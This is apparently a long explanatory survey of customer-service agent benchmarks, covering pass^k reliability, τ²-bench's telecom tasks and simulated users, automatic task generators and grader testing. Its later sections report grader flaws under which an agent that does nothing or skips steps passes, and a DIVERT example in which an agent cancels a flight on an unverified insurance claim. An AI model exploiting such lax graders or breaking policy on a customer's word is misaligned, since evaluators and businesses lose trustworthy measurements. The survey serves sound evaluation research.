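| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 401 (79.1%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | 462 (91.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | 360 (71.0%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | 476 (93.9%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7.5%) | 453 (89.3%) |

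Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 passed all 20 trials on nearly twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ even more. Kimi-K3 solved 476 of the 507 tasks at least once, more than any other model in the paper, but solved only 68 reliably. Astra comes closer to always solving the same tasks. It never passed 147 of the tasks, some of which may be too hard for it. But a very consistent model will also fail all 20 trials if it reads a rule differently from the person who wrote the answer key, so I wouldn't assume that Astra is incapable of all 147.

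The paper's pass^20 figures are mostly higher than the shares in the table. For GPT-5.4 it gives 30.6% instead of 25.2%, because it uses the simpler estimate (c/n)^k, which counts a task with 19 successes in 20 trials as 0.36 instead of 0. The paper justifies this by noting that the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it barely separates models on hard tasks. That is a drawback when k equals the number of trials, but estimating pass^8 from the same 20 trials would have largely avoided it without the bias.

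Requiring an agent to pass every trial also magnifies faults in the test. ThinkingBox counts a trial as failed if a technical error interrupts it. If that happened in 1% of trials, a perfect agent would pass all 20 trials on about 82% of tasks (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). Occasional mistakes by the simulated user have the same effect.

### The Princeton reliability measures

An agent's pass^k falls when the agent becomes less consistent or less capable. A group at Princeton has tried to measure reliability separately from capability. Its public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, scores 15 models on twelve measures, grouped into consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the dashboard, takes these four categories from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

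They ran each task five times on two benchmarks: the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known faults, and GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants that browse the web and work with files.

The main measure of consistency is whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome. If a share p of the runs succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Other measures compare the actions the agent took in each run, their order, and the cost of the run.

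An earlier version of the outcome formula gave 0 to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree, until four readers pointed out the mistake. The old scores are still useful because they equal the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 airline tasks has a copy of them. Two agents on that page had similar accuracy, 80.8% and 78.5%, but the first agent's runs all agreed on 17 tasks and the second's on only 13.

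Predictability measures how well an agent's confidence matches its results. After each run, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded. The main score is 1 minus the average squared difference between this confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that reports 90% confidence after a failed run loses 0.81 on that task, compared with 0.09 if it reports 30%. The dashboard also shows calibration, which is whether tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed about 80% of the time, and discrimination, which is whether successes get higher confidence than failures. An agent that says 70% every time and succeeds in 70% of tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone decide which tasks to check.

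To measure robustness, the researchers make tool calls fail at random, change the format of dates and field names, or reword the instructions. They then divide the agent's accuracy under these conditions by its normal accuracy, with a maximum score of 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Most models now cope well with failing tools, but some still do worse when the instructions are reworded.

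The safety score is 1 minus the product of how often the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its violations, as judged by gpt-4o. The overall score is the average of the other three headings. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency improved much less. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because large models have more ways to approach a task.

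The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because the two scales are different. On Princeton's dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% of tasks, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. A very weak agent can score 0.69 because consistent failure counts as consistency, and because its accuracy has little room to fall when the test is disturbed. Reliability therefore had much less room to rise than accuracy. The gap to a perfect score ranges from 0.31 to 0.13, which looks less like stagnation.

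A problem in the other direction is that the predictability score depends on accuracy. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy. Overall reliability should therefore rise somewhat as agents become more capable, even if they learn nothing about their own limits. This makes the small gains on GAIA more striking.

ThinkingBox offers some evidence on newer models that the dashboard doesn't include. Of GPT-5.4's successful trials, 39% were on tasks that it passed all 20 times. The figure is 71% for Claude Opus 5, 78% for GPT-6 Astra, and only 23% for Kimi-K3. So some recent models seem much more consistent than their predecessors, but a high average still doesn't guarantee consistency.

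In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### When every trial should have to succeed

The case for pass^k is clearest when an agent serves customers without supervision, because nobody checks its work before it takes effect and two customers with the same request should get the same answer. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

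However, the number of customers an agent fails depends on its average success rate, not on pass^k. If 1,000 customers each make one request and the agent's average success rate is 60%, it will fail about 400 of them, whether the failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread across all tasks. pass^k helps the company decide what to do about those failures. The company can find concentrated failures in testing and send those tasks to staff, while scattered failures require a check on every conversation. A company should therefore look at both average success and pass^k.

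The pass^k metric is usually too strict for work that someone reviews. A programmer who rejects a bad suggestion from a coding assistant loses about a minute. Variation between runs is even desirable for brainstorming. Pass@k is a better measure when failed attempts are harmless and success is easy to recognise, as with a program that has good tests. Customer service rarely meets these conditions, as the wrong lamp and the one-item exchange in τ-bench's shop illustrate.

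Even a perfect record over 20 trials is weak evidence that an agent is reliable enough to use unsupervised. An agent that fails a task 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 20 trials in a row. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think high-stakes work without supervision needs a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%. Showing even a 99.9% success rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

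## τ²-bench and simulated users who operate tools themselves

In τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, the customer can only talk, and the agent makes every change to the records. In telephone technical support, the customer may also need to act. A phone company's agent can look up the customer's account, but it can't switch off airplane mode on the customer's phone. It has to ask the customer to do it and then find out what happened.

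Sierra added tasks in which simulated users operate tools themselves in June 2025. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) call this setting dual control, meaning that both the agent and the user can change the shared environment with tools. The benchmark keeps revised versions of the retail and airline tasks and adds a telecom company whose customers have trouble with calls, mobile data or picture messages. The company has only 4 customers, 9 phone lines and 5 price plans. The agent has 13 tools for working with these records, and the simulated user has 30, nearly all for viewing or changing the settings of a simulated phone.

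### The formal model

τ-bench's formal model, a partially observable Markov decision process, has one decision-maker. τ²-bench uses the decentralised version, or Dec-POMDP, which has two. Each sees a different part of the situation and chooses its own actions, and a single reward depends on what the two achieve together. In symbols, it is

$$(\mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, \{\mathcal{O}_i\}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{M}), \qquad i \in \{\text{agent}, \text{user}\}$$

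In the telecom tasks, the components are:

- **State** ($\mathcal{S}$): the agent's database (accounts, lines and bills), the user's database (the phone's settings and signal), and the history of everything that both have done and said.
- **Actions** ($\mathcal{A}_i$): a tool call or a message. The agent can call `enable_roaming`, for example, and the user can call `toggle_airplane_mode`. Only one of them acts at a time.
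- **Observations** ($\mathcal{O}_i$): the result of one's own tool call, or a message from the other side. The agent never sees the phone's screen.
- **Transition function** ($\mathcal{T}$): how an action changes the state, and what each side observes as a result.
- **Reward** ($\mathcal{R}$): a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the state, such as whether mobile data works at the end.
- **Instructions** ($\mathcal{U}$): the user's private scenario and the agent's policy.
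- **Messages** ($\mathcal{M}$): anything that the two can write to each other in ordinary language.

The two databases affect each other. A customer abroad gets mobile data only if the agent has enabled roaming on the line and the customer has turned it on in the phone's settings. Restoring a line suspended for an unpaid bill takes more cooperation. The agent checks that the bill is overdue and sends a payment request, the customer pays, the agent confirms the payment and lifts the suspension, and the customer restarts the phone.

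In the general theory of Dec-POMDPs, every player tries to maximise the shared reward, but the simulated customer simply follows its scenario and does what the agent asks. Only the agent is being tested. The formalism is useful here mainly because it states exactly what the agent and the customer can each see and change.

### One support episode

Barres and colleagues give an example task in which the customer, John Smith, has had no service for hours. Before the conversation starts, the benchmark turns on airplane mode on Smith's phone and dislodges the SIM card. The simulated user's private instructions include Smith's name, his phone number and the symptom, but neither fault. The simulated user is to consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal.

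1. Smith reports the problem. The agent asks for identification and gets the name and number.
2. The agent looks up the customer by phone number. The account is active, and nothing in it explains the fault.
3. The agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether Smith can see any signal bars. The simulated user calls a tool that returns the phone's network status. The result shows that airplane mode is on and that the SIM card is invalid, but Smith mentions only airplane mode and the missing signal.
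4. The agent asks Smith to turn airplane mode off. The user's tool call changes the phone's database, and the status bar still shows no signal. Smith reports this.
5. The agent asks about the SIM card. The user checks it and reports that the phone doesn't recognise it.
6. The agent asks Smith to take the card out and put it back. The status bar now shows full signal, and Smith ends the conversation.

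The third step shows what the agent loses by working through someone else. The simulated user could see the whole diagnosis but passed on only what the agent had asked about, as a real customer might, so the agent had to ask another question to find the second fault.

A program grades the episode by checking only whether the phone has service. The telecom tasks rely entirely on conditions like this, whereas τ-bench compares the whole database with an expected copy. Such conditions can miss side effects. If the agent restored service but also moved Smith to a more expensive plan, the episode would still pass.

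### What guiding a user cost in 2025

Barres and colleagues tested four models, with four trials per task and gpt-4.1 as the simulated user. As an agent, gpt-4.1 succeeded in 74% of retail trials and 56% of airline trials, but only 34% of telecom trials. On telecom, OpenAI's o4-mini reached 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. As k rose, pass^k fell faster in telecom than in airline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, did about equally well in the two domains on single trials but was less consistent in telecom.

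A low score could mean that the agent can't work out what is wrong with the phone, or that it can't get the customer to fix it. To separate these, the researchers ran gpt-4.1 and o4-mini on the telecom tasks in three settings:

- **Default:** the agent and the simulated user each have their own tools and have to cooperate.
- **No user:** the agent gets a written summary of the problem and controls all the tools, including the phone's. In Smith's case it made eight tool calls in a row and stopped, without writing to anyone.
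- **Oracle plan:** the agent gets the list of tool calls that solve the task, for both sides, but still has to talk the user through the user's part.

gpt-4.1 scored 18 points lower in the default setting than with no user, and o4-mini scored 25 points lower. Both models did better when they knew the plan but still had to guide the user, and o4-mini improved more.

Barres and colleagues conclude that coordination and communication are critical bottlenecks "over pure reasoning capabilities". If they mean that these matter more than reasoning, their results don't support it. Communication was a serious problem for both gpt-4.1 and o4-mini, but both lost more points to failures that occurred even without a user. Adding 18 points to gpt-4.1's default score gives about 52% when it could operate the phone itself. It therefore lost about 48 points without a user and another 18 when it had to work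 with one. For o4-mini, the losses were about 33 and 25 points.

The drop also reflects more than the difficulty of communicating. Without a user, the agent reads the phone's output in full and gets the success criteria in writing. With a simulated customer, the agent depends on what the customer reports, and the customer sometimes makes a mistake that ruins the episode. The 18- and 25-point drops therefore measure the total effect of adding this particular simulated user.

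### Longer repairs

The telecom tasks vary a lot in length. Lost service is usually the easiest problem. Mobile data needs service first, and picture messages need both, so the faults can pile up:

| Problem | Tasks | Average number of actions needed | Most actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 29 | 2.3 | 8 |
| Mobile data | 36 | 4.3 | 8 |
| Picture messages | 49 | 6.0 | 12 |

Both models did worse on tasks that required more actions, and in the default setting they scored close to zero on tasks that required more than seven. One likely reason is that the customer's original problem persists until the last repair. The benchmark's designers checked that no task counts as solved before all of its solution steps are complete. An agent that has correctly fixed three of four faults may still hear from the customer that nothing works, and it has to keep going without concluding that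 its earlier fixes were wrong.

Removing the user raised scores by 30 to 40 points on short tasks but by less than 20 on the longest. Barres and colleagues take this as a hint that long tasks are hard in themselves, regardless of who operates the phone. That is probably right, since the agents did badly on long tasks in both settings. But the smaller gap is weak evidence that communication matters less on long tasks, because the difference between two scores has to shrink as both approach zero.

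### A more detailed manual

The telecom policy includes a troubleshooting manual. The original version explains how service, mobile data and picture messages work, lists common causes of trouble, and tells the agent how to check and fix each one. Barres and colleagues also wrote a workflow version, which gives more specific guidance on the order of steps for each type of problem. They expected it to help, and it did slightly, both in the default setting and without a user.

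The workflow manual had the opposite effect on agents that already had the plan, and both gpt-4.1 and o4-mini did worse with it than with the original manual. The researchers guess that two sets of directions confused the agents. This is plausible, because a workflow begins with diagnosis and the plan goes straight to the repairs, so an agent that tries to follow both may leave the plan to carry out checks it doesn't need. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Even so, a company that gives an agent a more detailed procedure may hurt its performance if the agent also gets directions from elsewhere.

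### Easy and difficult customers

Each telecom task is randomly assigned one of three persona settings. The easy persona is a 41-year-old office administrator who knows the basics of a smartphone, listens patiently and confirms each instruction. The hard persona is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming, interrupts with anxious questions, and may worry that restarting the phone will delete photos of the grandchildren. In the third setting, the simulated user gets no persona description.

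Agents tended to do better with the office administrator than with the librarian, as expected. Surprisingly, they did no better with the customer with no persona than with the librarian, and sometimes did worse. Barres and colleagues infer that developers should test agents on simulated users with well-defined personas before deployment.

The evidence for this is weak. Each task has only one persona, so comparing personas also means comparing different tasks. If the tasks were split evenly, each persona would have 38, and a score of 40% with one trial per task would have a 95% interval of about ±16 points. Running four trials per task narrows the interval only partly. Running all 114 tasks with all three personas would have given a much clearer answer. It would have tripled the cost but still been affordable, since one trial of every task in all three domains cost about $40 with gpt-4.1 as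 both the agent and the simulated user.

### How tools constrain the simulated user

Without tools, a simulated customer who is asked "What does your status bar show?" has to find the answer in its instructions or make one up. The task designer can try to anticipate such questions, but an agent might ask many things about a phone. τ²-bench stores the answers in the phone's database. The simulated user calls a tool, gets a short readable result such as "Airplane Mode is now OFF", and reports it. If the agent changes something that affects the phone, the next result reflects the change.

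Tools could also make the simulated user too capable. The language model playing the user might fix the phone by itself with its 30 phone tools, and the test would then measure that model instead of the agent. The user's prompt therefore allows a tool call only when the agent has asked for it, and forbids inventing the result. If the agent asks for several actions at once, the user must reply that it can do only one at a time.

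To test how well the simulated user worked, Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation in a set where gpt-4.1 played both the agent and the user. For every user message and tool call, the annotators checked whether the simulated user followed its guidelines and private instruction, used its tools correctly, and conversed naturally. An error counted as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

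| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Harmless errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

According to the caption of the paper's table, the annotators reported no critical errors in telecom, but the table lists three. The main text also gives a critical error rate of 6% for telecom, and an appendix includes an example of such an error, so the caption is probably wrong.

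The drop in total errors from 40% or more to 16% is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in critical errors is less certain, because three cases in 50 and six in 50 are compatible with the same underlying rate. It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the tools, because a telecom customer only wants a working phone, while a retail customer may have to remember a chain of conditional wishes. In airline conversations, 11 of the 47 errors were constraints that the simulated user forgot. Giving the retail and airline customers their own tools would help settle the question, but Barres and colleagues leave this to future work.

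In all eight telecom errors, the agent offered to transfer the customer to a human colleague, and the simulated user accepted and sent the signal that ends the conversation before the agent could make the transfer. This ruins the episode only if the transfer was part of the correct solution.

The retail conversations contain a worse version of this error. In one, the agent asked the simulated user to confirm a change to an order, as the policy requires. The user confirmed and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to make the change. Errors like this penalise agents for following the policy, because an agent that changed the order without asking would have finished in time.

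The airline figure also casts doubt on Yao and colleagues' earlier finding that the simulated user caused only 2% to 4% of failed airline episodes. In τ²-bench, gpt-4.1 failed about 44% of airline trials. If 13% of all conversations contain an error that makes success impossible, the simulated user could account for up to 30% of the failures. The two studies used different models and versions of the tasks, and some conversations may have contained more than one of the 13 errors, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. It may matter more that the annotators in the later study were looking specifically for the simulated user's mistakes.

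### Telecom scores in 2026

Telecom was the hardest domain for gpt-4.1 in 2025, but the leading models of 2026 do better on it than on retail. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 99.3% on telecom and 91.9% on retail, averaged over five trials. The telecom score amounts to about four failures in 570 attempts, since the domain has 114 tasks. The same document lists telecom scores of 98.7% for GPT-5.2 and 98.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 97.9% over ten trials, according to its own system card.

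Small differences between such figures are hard to interpret because companies run the test differently. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 98.0% for GPT-5.5 and 92.8% for GPT-5.4, both with the benchmark's original prompts and GPT-4.1 as the simulated user. It omits other companies' results because they used adjusted prompts. Different prompts may also explain why GPT-5.4 appears to score lower than the older GPT-5.2. Sierra also changed the tasks in March, when it released *τ³-Bench* (2026) with corrections to all three domains.

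Smaller models now also score highly. In Artificial Analysis' independent ranking, *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 lead with 99.1%, followed by GLM-4.7-Flash with 98.8%. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) no longer included the test among its tool-use results.

An agent that succeeds in 99% of default trials could gain at most one percentage point if the user were removed. The drop in success under dual control that Barres and colleagues measured in 2025 has therefore almost disappeared for the best agents, at least with this simulated user. But the simulated user is unusually good at operating the phone. When it decides to turn off airplane mode, the tool call turns off airplane mode, whereas a real retired librarian might open the wrong menu, or turn off Wi-Fi and report success. The hard persona makes the customer sound confused without making the phone any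 harder to operate. Barres and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that τ²-bench doesn't explicitly model the gap in knowledge between an expert and a novice.

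## Generating tasks and graders automatically

Writing the 165 tasks of τ-bench by hand was slow, and many of them still had faults. With so few tasks, scores also have wide error margins, and once the tasks are public, developers can study them or train on similar ones. A program could write thousands of new tasks overnight, but a generated task is useful only if an agent can solve it, the grader recognises a correct solution, and the request resembles something a customer might want. The program that generated the telecom tasks of τ²-bench guarantees that each task can be solved and partly guarantees that the grader recognises a correct solution.

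### Composing a task from phone faults

Barres and colleagues built the telecom tasks from small parts, each of which covers one thing that can be wrong. A part has three kinds of functions:

- Initialisation functions create the fault. `set_airplane_mode(True)` is one.
- Solution functions repair it. They have to be tools that the agent or the customer really has, such as `toggle_airplane_mode()`.
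- Assertion functions test the result, as `assert_service_status("connected")` does.

Parts that exclude each other, or that are alternatives, belong to the same group, and the generator takes at most one part from each. For example, a phone can't be in two network modes at once, so two faults that set different modes would have to share a group.

John Smith's task from the last section, with airplane mode on and a loose SIM card, combines two parts. The generator would build and check it like this:

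1. It picks the airplane mode fault from one group and the SIM card fault from another.
2. It runs both initialisation functions on a working phone. The phone now has no service, so the assertion fails, as it should.
3. It runs the first solution function, which turns airplane mode off. The assertion still fails because the SIM card is loose.
4. It runs the second solution function, which puts the card back in place. The phone has service, the assertion holds, and the generator keeps the task.

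In symbols, let $s_0$ be the working phone, $I$ the initialisation, $f_1, \dots, f_n$ the solution functions, and $A$ the assertions (1 if they all hold, otherwise 0). The generator requires

$$A\big(f_n \circ \dots \circ f_1 \circ I(s_0)\big) = 1, \qquad A\big(f_j \circ \dots \circ f_1 \circ I(s_0)\big) = 0 \ \text{ for every } j < n$$

The first condition means that the task has a solution that the grader accepts. The second rules out tasks with an unnecessary repair. If turning off airplane mode had been enough to restore service, an agent that never noticed the SIM card fault would have passed a task meant to test for both.

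A few parts can be combined into many tasks. A group with two alternatives gives three choices, including taking neither, so four such groups give 3⁴ − 1 = 80 combinations from eight parts, excluding the empty one. Barres and colleagues wrote 15 groups for the three kinds of complaint and got 2,285 tasks. They sampled 114 of these for the benchmark, balancing the kinds of complaint and the number of faults.

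None of this makes the tasks realistic. All 114 tasks involve at least two faults, 29 involve six or more, and six involve nine. A phone with nine faults is a good test of persistence, but it can't be a common reason for calling support. The agent's troubleshooting manual is also unusually convenient. Language models drafted it from the finished tasks and their solutions, so it probably covers every fault a customer can have, whereas real support staff encounter undocumented faults.

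Even with the generator, Barres and colleagues acknowledge, adding another business still depends heavily on human experts. For telecom, language models drafted the database, the simulated phone and the tests for both, but the researchers corrected the code by hand and then refined the tools, manual and parts together.

### Starting from the written policy

A generator could instead start from something most businesses already have, which is a document of rules. Levi and Kadar (2025), in *IntellAgent*, did this in January 2025, a few months before τ²-bench appeared. Their system works as follows:

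1. A language model splits the policy into separate rules and rates the difficulty of each.
2. For every pair of rules, it rates from 1 to 10 how likely the two are to come up in the same conversation. The rules and ratings form a graph.
3. A program picks a target difficulty and a first rule at random. It then moves from rule to rule until the difficulties add up to the target.
4. The language model writes a customer's story that involves the collected rules, and fills a database with matching records.
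5. A simulated customer talks to the agent. A critic, which is another call to the language model, then lists the rules that the conversation tested and the ones that the agent broke.

In the third step, the chance of moving from rule $g$ to rule $h$ is proportional to the rating $E_{gh}$ of the pair:

$$P(h \mid g) = \frac{E_{gh}}{\sum_{j} E_{gj}}$$

A rule rated 8 is therefore four times as likely to come next as one rated 2. Always moving to the highest-rated rule would produce clusters about a single subject. In one of the paper's examples, that method collects three rules about modifying a booking, while the weighted choice also includes one about cancelling.

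In one generated story, Emma Jones asks the shop to change her default address. She also asks about a recent order by her spouse, Liam Smith, and says she is entitled to see it. The agent should verify her identity, change the address, and refuse to discuss the order. This is a good idea for a test because asking about a spouse's order is natural, and an obliging agent might well discuss it.

But the published example has two mistakes. The story gives Emma's old address but leaves the new one as the placeholder "A2", so the simulated customer has to make up an address, and an end-state check couldn't grade the change. The generated shop also sells a green and a blue yoga mat with the same item number, so a task that asked the agent to swap one for the other would be impossible. Neither mistake affects whether the agent protects Liam's order. Running a solution before the test, as τ²-bench's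 generator does, would probably have exposed the missing address.

Levi and Kadar generated 1,000 stories for each of τ-bench's two businesses and compared six models' success rates on the two benchmarks:

| Model | τ-bench retail | IntellAgent retail | τ-bench airline | IntellAgent airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 71% | 46% | 70% |
| gpt-4o | 51% | 68% | 44% | 70% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 46% | 62% | 30% | 55% |
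| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 44% | 56% | 28% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 58% | 34% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31% | 48% | 21% | 40% |

Levi and Kadar validate their generated tests with correlations of 0.92 for retail and 0.98 for airline, but these are weaker evidence than they look because they come from only six models. The usual 95% interval for the retail figure runs from about 0.43 to 0.99. The models also differ so much that almost any sensible test would rank Gemini 1.5 Flash last. In retail, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads gpt-4o by 18 points on τ-bench but by 3 on IntellAgent, so a company choosing between these two top models could decide differently depending on which test it used.

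The two benchmarks also share their prompts, database structure and tools, all of which Yao and colleagues had prepared by hand. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work for a business where nobody has prepared these.

### Checking the plan before the conversation

IntellAgent uses a language model to judge each conversation and doesn't produce an answer key that a program could run. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates the answer key before the conversation. The group at Salesforce built it mainly to produce training data, but each of its plans has the same parts as a τ-bench task.

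A program first takes a random walk through the available tools, moving from one tool to another if the second can use the first one's output. It adds some policy rules, database records, a persona and examples of good tasks. A language model turns this material into a plan, which then has to pass three checks:

- A program runs every action in τ-bench's simulated business. This catches invented functions and arguments of the wrong type.
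- Unit tests written in Python from the policy look for violations, including actions that are forbidden only because of an earlier one.
- Several language models compare the resulting changes in the database with the customer's instruction, and the majority decides whether they match.

If a plan fails, a language model summarises the reasons and the generator tries again, at most three times for retail and five for airline. This feedback raised the share of plans that passed from 28% to 70%. The share of plans that are correct may be lower, because the 70% only measures how many passed the system's own checks. Repeated revision may produce some plans that pass because the committee overlooks their errors. This risk is greater because the same two models, gpt-4o and DeepSeek V3, both wrote and reviewed the plans.

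Longer tasks come from joining plans that have already passed. The policy tests reject a combination that would, for example, both return and cancel the same order. If the combination passes, a language model writes a single instruction that covers both plans, and the committee reviews the result. τ²-bench combines phone faults in a similar way, but here a language model has also written the parts being combined.

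A simulated customer then talks to a gpt-4o agent. About 67% of these conversations ended with the right database and the right facts, and Prabhakar and colleagues kept only those. This filter makes sense for training data, since a model shouldn't learn to imitate failures. But in a test it would remove every task that gpt-4o can't do, and those tasks are the most likely to distinguish better agents. Without the filter, some broken tasks would remain, so anyone building a test would have to read the failures and sort them, as Yao and colleagues did.

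The simulated customer drafts four replies and criticises them before choosing one. When it replaced the ordinary simulated customer, gpt-4o's average over five runs of τ-bench's retail tasks rose from 62.8% to 67.0%. The agent was the same, so the ordinary customer had probably caused some of its failures.

### Replacing the database with a language model

Even with generated tasks, somebody has to build working software for the tools to act on. AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps, took about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months to build. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal, 2026) cites this effort as the reason its method, proxy state-based evaluation, doesn't use a database.

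Suppose a customer has a balance of $450 and wants to add $100 from a bank account. A written scenario contains the customer's goal, the facts available to the customer and to the payment system, the expected final balance, and how the agent should behave. The agent sends its request to the account tool in ordinary language. A language model simulates the tool and, because the scenario lists the bank account as valid, replies that the transfer succeeded. Another model, the state tracker, reads the conversation and records a balance of $550. A judge, also a language model, compares this with the scenario and decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if it didn't, whether the agent or the customer caused the failure.

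The tracker rereads the whole history after each tool call. If it only updated its previous answer, an early mistake could persist until the end.

Chuang and colleagues report that human experts agreed with the judges more than 90% of the time. Two experts labelled 50 conversations. Agreement among both experts and the model was 94.7% on whether a simulated tool had made something up, 94.7% on whether the simulated customer had, and 82.7% on whether the agent had reached the goal. The reported figure may be the average of the three, 90.7%. But the agent's score depends on the third question, which has the lowest agreement. The other two are easier because tools and customers rarely made anything up (1.33% and 0.67% of runs), so a judge that always answered "no" would usually be right.

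Even the 82.7% may overstate how often the raters agreed. It could be an average over the three pairs of raters, since it can't be a share of 50 conversations (41 would be 82% and 42 would be 84%). In that case, all three raters agreed less than 82.7% of the time.

The loss of a real database has several consequences:

- The record can be wrong. When three people checked 50 of the tracker's intermediate states, 92% were correct. A database makes no such mistakes.
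- The level of the scores depends on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the original judge, success rates fell by 5 to 12 points, although the ranking of the five agents stayed the same. GPT-5 dropped from 85.8% to 75.8%, for example.
- The agent has less to get right. It describes what it wants in a sentence and never has to choose among dozens of functions or fill in exact arguments, which caused many of gpt-4o's failures in τ-bench's shop.

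The method is still useful before any software exists, because a company can test an agent against tools that exist only as a description and change the description as the product changes. The stable ranking suggests that the company can also use it to compare versions of an agent, provided that the judge stays the same. It shouldn't be used to claim that an agent completes 86% of requests.

### Branching from the middle of a conversation

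Varying the conversations is another way to get more out of a limited set of tasks. In ordinary repeated trials, the agent repeats the same greetings and identity checks in every run. DIVERT, a method introduced in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026), avoids this by saving the full state before each customer message, including the conversation, the database and the agent's internal state.

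After some complete runs, a language model picks the customer message that, if changed, would most affect the agent's behaviour. It writes three alternatives that should keep the customer's goal. A program turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, selects the alternative least similar to the original, and resumes the conversation from the saved copy.

In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight but can't prove they bought insurance, and the agent correctly leaves the booking alone. In the branch, the customer gives an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancels the flight even though the airline's record shows no insurance.

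Nakash and colleagues compared 12 complete runs per task with 8 complete runs and 4 branches, on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The open model gpt-oss-120b played both the agent and the customer:

| Method | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure (average per domain) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 complete runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 runs and 4 branches, ordinary customer messages | 15.1 | 75 |
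| 8 runs and 4 branches, full method | 16.2 | 81 |

The full method finds 19% more failures for the same number of agent tokens (the units of text that a model produces and its provider charges for). More than half of this gain comes from skipping the openings, since branches with ordinary messages already reach 15.1. The varied messages matter more for finding new weak spots, but the improvement is modest, from 78 failing tasks to 81. Some of the additional failures may also be repeats, because if the agent made an irreversible mistake before the branching point, the branch will fail whatever the customer writes.

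Changing what customers say can also invalidate the answer key, because each τ-bench instruction is meant to allow only one outcome. Nakash and colleagues had a language model check whether messages in the airline tasks still served the task's purpose. It flagged 25.3% of the new messages and 28.1% of the original ones. The new messages were no worse by this measure, but a check that rejects more than a quarter of the original messages is probably too crude to show whether the answer key still applies.

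DIVERT is therefore better suited to debugging agents than to ranking them. A developer can read each new failure and discard the unfair ones. Because the branches are designed to provoke failures, their failure rate doesn't measure how often the agent would fail with ordinary customers.

### Writing the grader automatically

A new task also needs a grader. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to write graders, but first tested the existing ones. For 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, a program derived several attempts from the answer key. Some were correct, such as the reference solution with a harmless extra lookup. Others were wrong, including one that did nothing and near-misses that skipped a step or changed an argument slightly.

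The official grader judged every attempt correctly on 89 of the tasks. On 33 others, it accepted at least one near-miss, and it accepted an average of 47% of the near-misses per task. On the remaining 24, all airline tasks, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database check. Of these 24 tasks, 23 have no other check, so the same agent gets full marks on them.

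The 33 tasks are the more serious problem, because a capable agent could easily make that kind of mistake. The other 24 can still catch an agent that changes something it shouldn't, but they also give credit to an agent that crashes before sending a message.

A coding agent generates a grader from the task, a list of the tools and the initial database, without seeing the answer key or any attempt at the task. The grader is a Python function that takes the conversation and the database before and after it, and returns pass or fail. Veritas adds three things to the coding agent's instructions: a list of the evidence the grader will have, a searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, and nine principles for writing graders that are neither too strict nor too lenient.

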